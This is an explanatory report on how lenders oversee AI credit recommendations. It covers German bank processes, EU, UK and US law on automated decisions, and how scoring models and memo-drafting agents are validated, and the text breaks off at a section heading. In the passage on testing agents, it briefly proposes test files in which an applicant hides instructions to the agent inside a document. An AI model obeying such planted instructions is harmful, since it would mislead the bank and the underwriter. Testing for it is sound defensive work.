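# Human oversight of AI recommendations in credit and risk decisions

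## How a credit decision is made and where AI enters it

A credit decision is a lender's choice of whether to lend to an applicant, how much, at what price and on what conditions. In many banks, software now scores the applicant or proposes an answer, and an officer accepts or changes the proposal. "Officer" here means the person with authority to make or sign the decision, who may be a loan officer, underwriter, credit analyst or risk analyst. The software's proposal is called a recommendation, and an officer's departure from it, in either direction, is called an override. Human oversight covers everything the officer does between receiving the recommendation and signing. Regulators often rely on this oversight as a safeguard, but how much it improves decisions depends a good deal on when the officer is involved and what the officer knows.

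### What the lender is trying to predict

Lending depends on a forecast of losses from default. The probability of default is the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a stated period, often a year. The loss given default is the share of the outstanding debt that the lender does not recover, even after selling any collateral. The expected loss is the product of these two figures and the amount outstanding. For example, a €10,000 loan with a 5% probability of default and a 60% loss given default has an expected loss of €300.

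Suppose the same loan earns the lender €800 if the borrower repays and costs €6,000 if the borrower defaults. Writing p for the probability of default, approval pays on average when

(1 − p) × 800 > p × 6,000,

which holds when p is below 800/6,800, or about 11.8%. Real lenders add staff costs, capital requirements and legal limits, but the cut-off works in the same way. It also shows why calibration matters, that is, agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If 15% of the borrowers whom a model puts at 10% go on to default, the lender will approve them all and lose money on them.

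A lender can err by approving a loan that fails or by refusing one that the borrower would have repaid. In the example, a bad approval costs seven and a half times as much as a wrong refusal, so a lender will tolerate quite a few wrong refusals. Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) illustrates this general property of classifiers with skin lesions, where a doctor who wants to catch more cancers will usually raise more false alarms too. An officer who overrides refusals more or less at random makes the same trade, approving some good borrowers and some bad ones. Overrides reduce both errors only when the officer knows something that the score leaves out. Failed loans appear on the lender's books but refused applicants do not, so the lender gets more feedback on its bad approvals than on its wrong refusals.

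### One consumer loan in Germany

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of how people and software share this work. It reconstructs the German process for consumer loans of up to about one million euros. Banks involve more people for larger loans.

The applicant applies online, at a branch or through an intermediary. At a branch, a front-desk advisor helps with the form, which matters because bankers often cite input errors as a reason applications fail. The bank's own records of income, spending and account history feed an internal rating. A credit bureau, usually Schufa, supplies an outside score based on such things as missed payments, credit cards and current loans. This score carries enough weight that the EU's highest court has ruled on when relying on it amounts to an automated decision. The bank's system combines the rating and the score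 and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means the advisor should generally approve the loan, and red means the advisor should reject it. Yellow means the system has reached no clear answer, so the advisor contacts a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system. The bankers call this the four-eyes principle, the rule that two people must examine a decision before it takes effect.

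Advisors appear to have little say over a green or red light. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by the Berlin research institute where most of the team works, reports that front-desk staff have no authority to decide when the data are clear, apart from individual special solutions. *Crediting Humans* describes staff who deviate from recommendations, or bypass the system altogether, in special circumstances. The two accounts are consistent if exceptions are uncommon and need a colleague's support. One advisor recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan, which the advisor had thought impossible until a colleague found the case understandable and suggested processing it by hand. In an ordinary red case, however, the advisor may only be able to tell the applicant the result.

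Züger and colleagues based this account on a roundtable of 13 experts and 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, and the others came from places such as debt counselling, research, Schufa and BaFin, the German financial supervisor. Such interviews are good evidence of how a process runs and what insiders think of it, but weak evidence that the human steps improve lending, since the team had no repayment data and did not compare the process with a fully automated one. Several interviewees praised human expertise, which is to be expected because they provide it themselves.

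The team soon gave up looking for one person checking one machine's recommendation, because the "human in the loop" turned out to be several people in several connected loops. Managers set the rules that produce the traffic light, and IT staff put them into code. The bureau develops and revises its score separately. Advisors shape what goes into the system, analysts decide the unclear cases, and internal and external auditors periodically review the whole process. Online applicants with no advisor also do part of the work, since the outcome depends on how well they describe their circumstances in data fields. A mistake in one loop can pass through the others unnoticed.

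### How much of this is AI?

The interviewees said the German systems used if-then rules chosen by management, not machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past data. Some staff who used the systems every day still called them AI, and HIIG warns that such confusion can lead people to accept recommendations uncritically or to question them too much.

Other European banks have gone further. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) covered 13 banks from nine countries. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring, mostly to support human decisions, though banks sometimes fully automate decisions on small retail loans. None of the 13 used generative AI for scoring. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that decision-tree models dominate, but caution against generalising because the sample was small and supervisors had picked it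 from banks already using AI. They also note that it is still unclear whether logistic regression, a standard statistical method in credit scoring, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

The workshops also showed that "human in the loop" meant very different things at different banks. At some, it meant only that someone would explain the credit decision to a customer who asked.

### Scores, recommendations and drafted memos

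AI support comes in three forms, and each leaves the officer different work. A score is a number, such as a probability of default, that the officer or a bank policy must still turn into a decision. A full recommendation proposes the decision itself, including whether to approve or refuse the credit, the amount and the price. An agent is a system built on a language model that carries out several steps by itself, such as reading documents, querying databases and drafting a memo for the officer.

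The Canadian bank TD announced an agent of this type for mortgages and home equity credit in May 2026 (TD, 2026). It sorts the client's documents, extracts the key information, calculates income, compares the figures with some of the bank's policy requirements, checks consents and looks for discrepancies, then writes a summary for the underwriter. Crosman (2026) reports in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* that the agent also gathers missing documents. TD says that this stage now takes under three minutes on average, down from 15 hours, and that the results are more accurate, but its announcement gives no error rates.

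*MortarBench* (2026) tests AI on mortgage underwriting, including the routine job of comparing an applicant's bank statement with the financial profile on the application and with the lending guidelines. General-purpose models without special adaptation had weak accuracy, and a purpose-built agent did better. This is consistent with TD's experience, since TD also built its own system, but it suggests that officers should not assume the income figure in a well-written memo is correct.

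Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, ranks agentic AI systems by how much authority they are given. In lending, a system may retrieve credit data, recommend terms, issue terms that a person has approved, or approve, deny or price the loan alone. Han argues that a lender needs more evidence of how a decision was made as the system's authority increases, and that an agent which only summarises a file leaves the decision with the human reviewer. That is right about formal authority, but the summary can still influence the decision. If an officer reads the summary instead of the file, and the agent has left out a debt, that omission can determine the outcome.

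Lending to companies follows the same pattern but involves longer documents. McKinsey's *The future is agentic* describes one set of agents that takes in annual reports and drafts an analysis, another that checks completeness, logic and policy compliance, and a third that assembles the result for a credit officer to edit and approve. McKinsey, which advises banks on such projects, reports that one institution halved the time it spends on financial-risk analyses.

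After making a loan, a bank must monitor the borrower and set money aside for likely losses. Advisers interviewed for *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) said that banks use AI to refresh credit scores, update collateral values and check whether a mortgaged property is up for sale. People still decide how large the loss allowance should be, mainly because the bank must be able to explain the figure to auditors and regulators.

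### What people add, and how they go wrong

The best argument for involving an officer is soft information, knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put into data fields. A German business customer advisor told Züger and colleagues about a man who had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement. The rating system treated him as having no income, although his severance pay easily covered the ten months until his pension started.

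But soft information can be prejudice. In the same study, an advisor complained that colleagues in the credit department turn down sound customers because the bank once had a default in the customer's industry. A financial researcher mentioned a lender that will refuse a loan on an employee's bad gut feeling even when everything else looks good. Without repayment records, nobody can tell which of these judgements helped.

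Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough scrutiny, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An officer's circumstances may encourage either tendency. Züger and colleagues list bonuses, fear of punishment for a wrong decision and the officer's idea of the profession among the things that affect how readily people depart from a recommendation.

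### What the human is there for

Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and one person can fill several of them. Züger and colleagues add the last role in the table. The lending examples for the interface and special-case roles come from the German interviews, and the other examples are illustrations.

| Role | Purpose | Example in lending |
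|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, fit a general rule to a particular case | An officer sees that the software counted a yearly bonus as monthly pay |
| Resilience | Take over from a failing system, or stop it | Staff assess loans by hand during an outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision legitimate | An officer explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | Treat the applicant as a person | The applicant can talk to someone |
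| Accountability | Carry responsibility | An officer answers for a failed loan |
| Stand-in | Show that the lender has done something about automation | A signature on every file |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A manual step before the bank pays out |
| Warm body | Preserve a job | A post survives although software does its work |
| Interface | Connect people with the system | An advisor helps enter the data |
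| Special case | Spot a case the system cannot represent and handle it differently | An advisor takes a parental-leave case out of the system |

Züger and colleagues would also widen the resilience role to include yellow lights, where the system hands an uncertain case to an analyst as its designers intended and has not broken down. In the special-case role, by contrast, the person has to notice the problem without a prompt, perhaps while the system shows a red light with high confidence.

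Human reviewers can correct some of a system's errors and still miss many others. Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of the system's accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44% were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap is not an exact measure of the effect of human review.

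In the bad version of the accountability role, the person mainly absorbs blame. M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". Elish's related term, "moral crumple zone", describes an operator who takes the blame and so shields the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. Crootof and colleagues argue that responsibility can be legitimate when the human has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Review is meaningful under nearly the same conditions, when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, and uses them. An officer who signs eighty memos a day without seeing the files is held responsible but meets few of these conditions.

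### Two rules that are easy to confuse

Most oversight proposals include some form of the rule that no AI output takes effect until an officer has reviewed it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) applies this rule to bank loans. In its version, a loan officer or risk manager reviews each recommendation, considers circumstances such as a recent job change, and then approves or overrides it. They can also pause the system if they find systematic bias.

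Under a different rule, no AI output reaches an officer unchecked. This requires a gate, a control point that releases an output only once it passes stated checks, and can otherwise return, hold or escalate it. *CredWise* (2026), a design for credit-risk agents, comes close to this rule. It proposes that the system control an agent's tools, its data and how its output appears to the reviewer. It also cautions that automated judgements may be consistent but may not agree with human ones, which is a problem for any gate where a second model approves the first model's work.

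Checking a model before launch does not satisfy this rule. TD says its AI models must pass a series of checks "before they come into contact with humans" and that its staff keep monitoring them afterwards, but an approved model can still produce a wrong memo about a particular borrower.

A lender can follow either rule without the other. If it requires only the officer's signature, a memo that overstates income goes to a busy person who may not recalculate the figure. Software at the gate can compare that figure with the payslips, but if no signature is required, it can then issue the loan without anyone looking. The two rules also catch different mistakes. A gate suits errors that can be tested against documents or written policy, such as wrong arithmetic, missing papers and breached limits. It would have passed the refusal of the man with the severance pay, because every field in his file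 was correct. An officer might have caught that mistake, unless knowing about the gate had made the officer read less carefully.

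## When the law treats a decision as human

In the European Union, the rules for refusing someone a loan depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

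The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interprets this right as a ban that binds lenders even if no applicant invokes it. A lender may still automate the decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if the applicant has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In each case, the applicant must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

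Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a lender cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by adding an officer. The officer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the officer routinely applies the machine's output and has no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

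### The Schufa judgment

The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau Schufa. She asked Schufa to give her her data and delete entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

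In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), case C-634/21, the judges held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They found the word "decision" broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay, and Schufa produced that probability automatically. The score also affected applicants significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is poor.

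The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a "preparatory act", the bureau would not have to give the applicant an explanation, because it would not have made a decision. The bank would have to give one but could not, because banks generally do not know how the bureau calculated the score.

The judges paid little attention to the bank's own reviewer. They asked whether the bureau calculated the score automatically and how much weight the bank gave it. If an officer refuses nearly everyone with a poor score, Article 22 therefore still applies to the bureau, however carefully the officer reads each file. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that human involvement made no difference because bank staff followed the scores anyway. That is a fair account of the effect, but it goes further than the text, because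 the judges made no finding about how bank staff work. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the score. A bureau whose customers use its scores differently could argue for a different result.

The judgment gives no threshold for "strongly". Suppose 1,000 applicants have poor scores and officers refuse 980 of them. That refusal rate may reflect strong reliance on the score, but careful officers would also refuse most of these applicants if the score is any good. The rate alone therefore cannot show whether officers reviewed the cases carefully.

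The judgment concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. A bank that uses its own model both calculates the score and makes the decision, so it can explain both, and whether the decision counts as human depends on what its officer does. In the German traffic-light process, the analyst's decision on a yellow case probably counts as human. But if an advisor cannot change a red light, the refusal does not seem to be a human decision, even though a person announces it.

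Regulators have taken a similar view of other bureaus. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports on a September 2025 ruling against the credit agency KSV1870, whose assessment had led an energy supplier to reject a customer. The Austrian authority found that calculating and sending the risk indicator was itself a prohibited automated decision.

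### Explaining the score

Once a decision counts as automated, the applicant is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment found her credit standing too weak. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

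According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The judges suggested telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result. A lender might, for example, tell an applicant that another €300 of monthly income would have led to approval. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

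This right belongs to the applicant, but it also helps the officer. An officer who cannot find out what determined a score has little basis for deciding that it does not fit the applicant.

The Hamburg data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 over its explanations of automated decisions. The HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the company's software rejected credit card applications from several customers despite their good credit standing, with no human involved, and that the company did not give them adequate information when they asked why. The regulator reduced the fine substantially because the company then cooperated and made considerable efforts to improve its process. The company accepted the penalty. Berlin's regulator had earlier fined a bank €300,000 in a similar case, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated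 decision-making*.

Both fines were for poor explanations of openly automated decisions. Neither regulator had to judge whether an officer's review was real, so the cases offer little guidance to a lender whose officers sign every refusal.

### Which lending the AI Act covers

The GDPR regulates the decision, while the EU's AI Act also regulates the system behind it. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except for systems that detect financial fraud. Companies are not natural persons, so an agent that drafts a memo on a manufacturing company's accounts falls outside this category. But a sole trader is a natural person, and a tool that scores a company's director personally could also be covered.

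The Act applies only to AI, and its preamble excludes software that merely executes rules written entirely by people. The if-then traffic lights that Züger and colleagues found in German banks may therefore fall outside the Act, but they are still subject to Article 22, which applies to automated processing of any kind.

A vendor may also claim an exemption under Article 6(3) of the Act, which covers some systems that perform a preparatory or narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk of harm. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate such things as their economic situation, as credit scoring does. Software that only sorts payslips from bank statements has a good claim to the exemption. The claim is much weaker for an agent that calculates an applicant's income, compares it with lending policy and writes a summary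 for the underwriter, even though a person still makes the decision.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 governs human oversight of high-risk systems. It is addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The lender that uses the system is the deployer. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

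- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. An officer should know, for example, if a model learned mainly from salaried borrowers and does badly with the self-employed.
- Remain aware of automation bias. The Act mentions in particular systems that provide recommendations for people to decide on, which describes most credit software.
- Interpret the output correctly. A 10% probability of default means one thing over a year and another over the life of a mortgage.
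- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. If an override takes three forms and a manager's approval, the officer has this power mostly on paper.
- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. In a bank this will usually be a job for a risk manager, who might suspend a model that has started to misread payslips.

The Act also requires two competent people to confirm a result separately (the four-eyes principle), but only for certain biometric identification systems, not for loans.

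### What the lender must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the lender's own duties. The lender must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist the decision, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

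The Act treats a bank's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the bank complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Banks keep the logs with the records that those rules already require. They must still appoint competent people with real authority.

That duty matters more now because the general training duty is weaker. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require companies to support their staff in developing AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An officer who oversees a high-risk credit system will still need the "necessary" competence.

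The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the lender of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it still applies when an officer signs off on the decision. This makes it wider than the GDPR right, which depends on the decision being automated. However, it applies only if the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

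The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers request an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision is not based solely on that processing. Its rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86 of the AI Act, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

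### Who has to prevent automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act covers awareness of automation bias but does not clearly make anyone responsible for reducing it. The explicit duty falls on the provider, who must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. But psychological research links the bias to tiredness, workload, training and accountability as well as to screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the lender controls most of the other factors, yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias. The risk is that providers will put a warning in the manual and do nothing more.

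Article 14 of the Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning that changes nothing should not be enough. They also think it plausible to read the lender's duty to provide competence, training and support together with Article 14. The lender would then have to raise awareness too, at least as far as it controls the causes of the bias.

The instructions for use offer another route. Article 14 allows the provider to identify oversight measures for the lender to carry out, and Article 26 requires the lender to follow the instructions. If the instructions capped the number of files an officer could review in a day, the lender would arguably have to respect the cap. But nothing clearly requires the provider to set one, and a provider that sells software on the promise of faster decisions has a good reason not to. Article 26 also leaves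 the lender free to organise its own staff and resources in carrying out the provider's measures.

The division of responsibility matters much less when a bank builds its own model, because the bank is then both provider and deployer. The objection is strongest when the bank buys the system from a vendor, since each can plausibly say the other is responsible.

Enforcement is harder because one bad decision rarely proves bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the conditions of review, for instance by checking time stamps for signs that officers were not paying attention. They also note that calling a decision biased presupposes knowing the right answer. In their hiring example, the provider and the employer may not even agree on what a fair selection is. Lending is somewhat easier, at least for approved loans, because the lender eventually learns whether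 the borrower repays. But default forecasts often cover a year, and the Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months. A lender that kept logs only that long could delete the record of a review before anyone knew how the loan had turned out.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider anxious to comply might overcorrect by designing a system that encourages officers to distrust good recommendations. The resulting errors would harm both the lender and the applicants whom officers wrongly refused.

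### The new dates, and the systems that may never be covered

The high-risk duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, they will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the regulation postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the rule that classifies a credit system as high-risk is in the postponed part. A lender can therefore argue that no credit system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that the right in Article 86 does not apply before then.

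The bigger dispute concerns systems already on the market when the duties begin. The Act covers these only if their design changes significantly after that date. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* compares the old and new wording and shows that the cut-off, previously 2 August 2026, is now the date the duties begin. Credit systems launched in the 16 months between the two dates have therefore gained an exemption.

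The exemption applies to a type and model of system, and it depends on the date that model was first sold or used. If a vendor sells a scoring system to one bank in November 2027, it can sell the unchanged design to other banks in 2029 under the exemption. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system launched before the deadline "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and said it gives companies an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early.

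The opposing argument is that companies need legal certainty and should not have to rebuild products that were lawful at launch. The Act's preamble gives similar reasons in an extract published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

How much the exemption matters for credit depends on what counts as a significant change. Lenders retrain and recalibrate their models as the economy changes, so few scoring systems stay unchanged. The preamble equates "significant change" with "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change the provider did not plan for in the system's original conformity assessment, but an older system may never have had one. Replacing a scorecard with a language-model agent would surely count as a significant change, but it is much less clear that refitting the existing scorecard to last year's defaults would.

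The exemption is only from the AI Act. If an older system rejects a borrower in 2028, the borrower may have no rights under Article 86, but the GDPR and consumer credit law will still apply.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling. A lender whose officers mostly confirm scores may therefore have to show that their involvement is meaningful.

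The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, described meaningful involvement in its guidance on AI. The guidance predates the Act, and the regulator placed it under review when the Act became law. Under the guidance, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and other factors, and have the authority and competence to disagree. The regulator regards routine confirmation as a token gesture.

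Whether a decision counts as human matters less in the UK than in the EU, however. UK lenders may now automate most significant decisions that do not use especially sensitive data, such as health records, as long as they inform the applicant and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. They therefore have less reason to add an officer who has no real influence on the decision.

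In US federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, mainly an anti-discrimination law, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to notify applicants of a refusal and give the specific principal reasons, either in the notice or on request. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Act and the rule do not require a human to review the decision. They also protect business applicants, although the notice rules are lighter for larger businesses.

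Regulation B still affects how a lender records an officer's work. When a lender combines a score with human judgement, the regulation's official commentary requires the reasons for a refusal to come from the stage at which the application failed. If it failed on the score, the lender must give the factors in the score. If it passed the score and an officer then refused it, the lender must give the reasons the officer actually considered. The lender is in breach if an officer signs a refusal that the model has already determined and then writes a more sensible-sounding explanation.

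The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in circulars in 2022 and 2023. It said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, and that ticking the closest item on the bureau's sample form is not enough if that item does not reflect the real reason. The circulars only interpret existing rules, so lenders must give specific reasons even if the bureau withdraws the circulars.

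### The criteria for a meaningful review

The European and British rules use different words but set much the same criteria for a reviewer. US law requires none of them, although its rule on truthful reasons depends on what the officer actually considered.

| Criterion | Legal source | A review that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | AI Act Articles 14 and 26; EU and UK data protection guidance | An advisor cannot change a red light |
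| Competence | AI Act Article 26; EU and UK guidance | An officer does not know what period the default estimate covers |
| Information | AI Act Article 14; EU and UK guidance | An officer reads the agent's summary and cannot open the file |
| Time | Implied by "necessary support" in AI Act Article 26 and by the need for effective oversight | An officer has two minutes for a forty-page file |
| Actual use | EU guidelines on Article 22; the UK test | An officer may override the system but confirms every result without looking |

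Time has the weakest legal basis, since none of these provisions sets a minimum time per file or a maximum number of files per officer. Yet an officer without enough time can hardly make use of the other conditions. A lender can document authority and competence with a job description and a training certificate, but it needs records of how its officers handled real applications to show that they had enough time and used it.

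## Approving an AI system before it may advise officers

Before any officer relies on an AI system, the lender has to decide whether the system as a whole is good enough to give advice. Suppose a bank wants an agent to read mortgage applicants' payslips and bank statements, calculate their income and draft a memo for the underwriter. The bank should first enter the agent in an inventory, write down what it is for, rate its risk, have independent people test it and name someone to approve it. After launch, the bank should monitor the agent and approve it again when something important changes. Banks developed this routine for statistical models, and it works less well for agents.

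### Listing the system and rating its risk

An inventory entry combines information from the business team, the IT department and the vendor. It records what the system is, who owns it, which model it runs on and where the bank uses it. The simplest failure is a missing entry, which leaves the system untested. This can happen when a vendor adds a memo-drafting feature to loan software the bank already has, or when an officer pastes a company's accounts into a public chatbot.

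The bank then uses the business case and what it knows about the system's data to write a statement of purpose and limits. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of new US guidance for bank examiners, the statement may set out what the system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, which data it may access, what actions it could take and when a person may need to review or suspend it. For the mortgage agent, the bank might allow income calculations for salaried applicants but not for the self-employed. This limit achieves little if it exists only in a document. If the software accepts a self-employed applicant's file and produces a confidently worded memo, the officer may not know that the bank never approved the agent for such cases.

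The purpose statement helps set the risk tier, which determines how thoroughly the bank tests the system and how senior the approver must be. The tier depends on factors such as the consequences of a wrong decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how much the system does alone. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters and supervises US national banks, tells its examiners that technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. It notes that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting (OCC, 2026).

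That comparison makes sense, but a bank could misuse it. A credit memo is an internal draft, so a bank might put the mortgage agent in a low tier even though the memo influences the underwriter's decision.

The OCC also allows the tier to depend on the degree of human oversight, which can lead to circular reasoning. A bank may give the agent a low tier because an officer signs every decision, and then test the agent lightly because of its low tier. The officer then has to catch more errors, although nobody has checked whether the officer can. It would be safer to set the tier as if officers accepted every recommendation, and to lower it only if the bank has evidence that they catch important errors.

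### Testing a scoring model

In model validation, people independent of a model's developers test it before and during use. They need the model, its documentation and the data behind it. Their report lists the model's weaknesses and may restrict how the bank can use it. The US research organisation FinRegLab (2026) notes that machine learning can predict credit risk more accurately than traditional statistical models, reducing both mistaken refusals and loans to people who cannot repay. But it can make models more complex, which gives validators more to examine.

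For a model that estimates the probability of default, validators can use well-established tests. They usually start with ranking power, which is how well the model ranks riskier borrowers above safer ones. A common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher probability of default than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Many banks report the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.75 gives a Gini of 0.5.

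Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. If a model estimates every borrower's probability of default at twice its true value, the ranking and the AUC stay the same. But with the 11.8% cut-off from the earlier loan example, the lender would refuse everyone whose true probability was above 5.9%. Conversely, a model that gives every applicant the average default rate is well calibrated overall but cannot tell a good borrower from a bad one.

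To test calibration, validators group loans by predicted probability and count the defaults. Among 1,000 loans with a predicted probability of 10%, they expect about 100. If the defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be

√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5,

so 150 defaults would be more than five standard deviations too many. Defaults are not independent, however, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. Validators therefore have to judge whether the model is wrong or the year was unusually bad.

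The usual check on stability compares today's applicants with those the bank used to build the model. Suppose 50% of the original applicants fell into the low-risk band, 30% into the middle and 20% into the high-risk band. The shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The population stability index adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the bands:

(0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) + 0 + (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.24.

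By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large shift, so this bank should investigate. To find out whether the model has become less accurate, validators have to repeat the ranking and calibration tests on recent loans, because the index does not measure accuracy.

A system can pass all three tests and still be unreliable. The repayment data leave out refused applicants and may come entirely from years when few borrowers defaulted. A vendor may also refuse to reveal how its model works, so the validators have to test the results without knowing how the model produced them.

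### Why an agent needs other tests

These tests need a number to compare with an outcome. The mortgage agent produces a memo, which can be wrong even if the borrower repays. Suppose the memo overstates the applicant's income by €600 a month and leaves out a car loan, but the applicant keeps up the payments. In the repayment data, this looks like a good recommendation. The bank could still measure the default rate on loans the agent recommended, but that would take a long time and would not show which part of a memo was wrong.

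Validators need a set of application files for which they already know the right answers. They can compare each figure in the agent's memo with the documents, look for missing debts, and check whether the agent applied the bank's policy correctly and whether the evidence supports its argument. The set should include difficult files, such as files with poor scans, conflicting payslips or instructions to the agent that an applicant has hidden in a document.

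They also need to run each file more than once, because a language model can produce different text from the same input. If an agent leaves out a particular debt in one run out of 20, a single test will miss the problem 95% of the time.

Even a good test result leaves much uncertainty about rare errors. If validators test 300 representative files and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. For a bank that produces 20,000 memos a year, that would mean up to 200 seriously wrong memos. System approval therefore cannot replace checks on each memo.

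A vendor's update can leave a bank with a validation report for a system it no longer uses. A bank's own scorecard stays the same until someone at the bank changes it, but an agent often runs on another company's language model, which that company may update or replace. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework recognises that banks may need to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model risk work when a system gives variable output or relies on continuously updated models. A bank can ask the vendor for advance notice of updates and keep using a fixed version while it repeats its tests. But vendors eventually withdraw old versions, so this mostly delays the problem.

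These tests don't show how officers will use the memo. An agent with a 2% error rate may be safe if officers check its figures but dangerous if they trust it because it is usually right.

### Approval, monitoring and fresh approval

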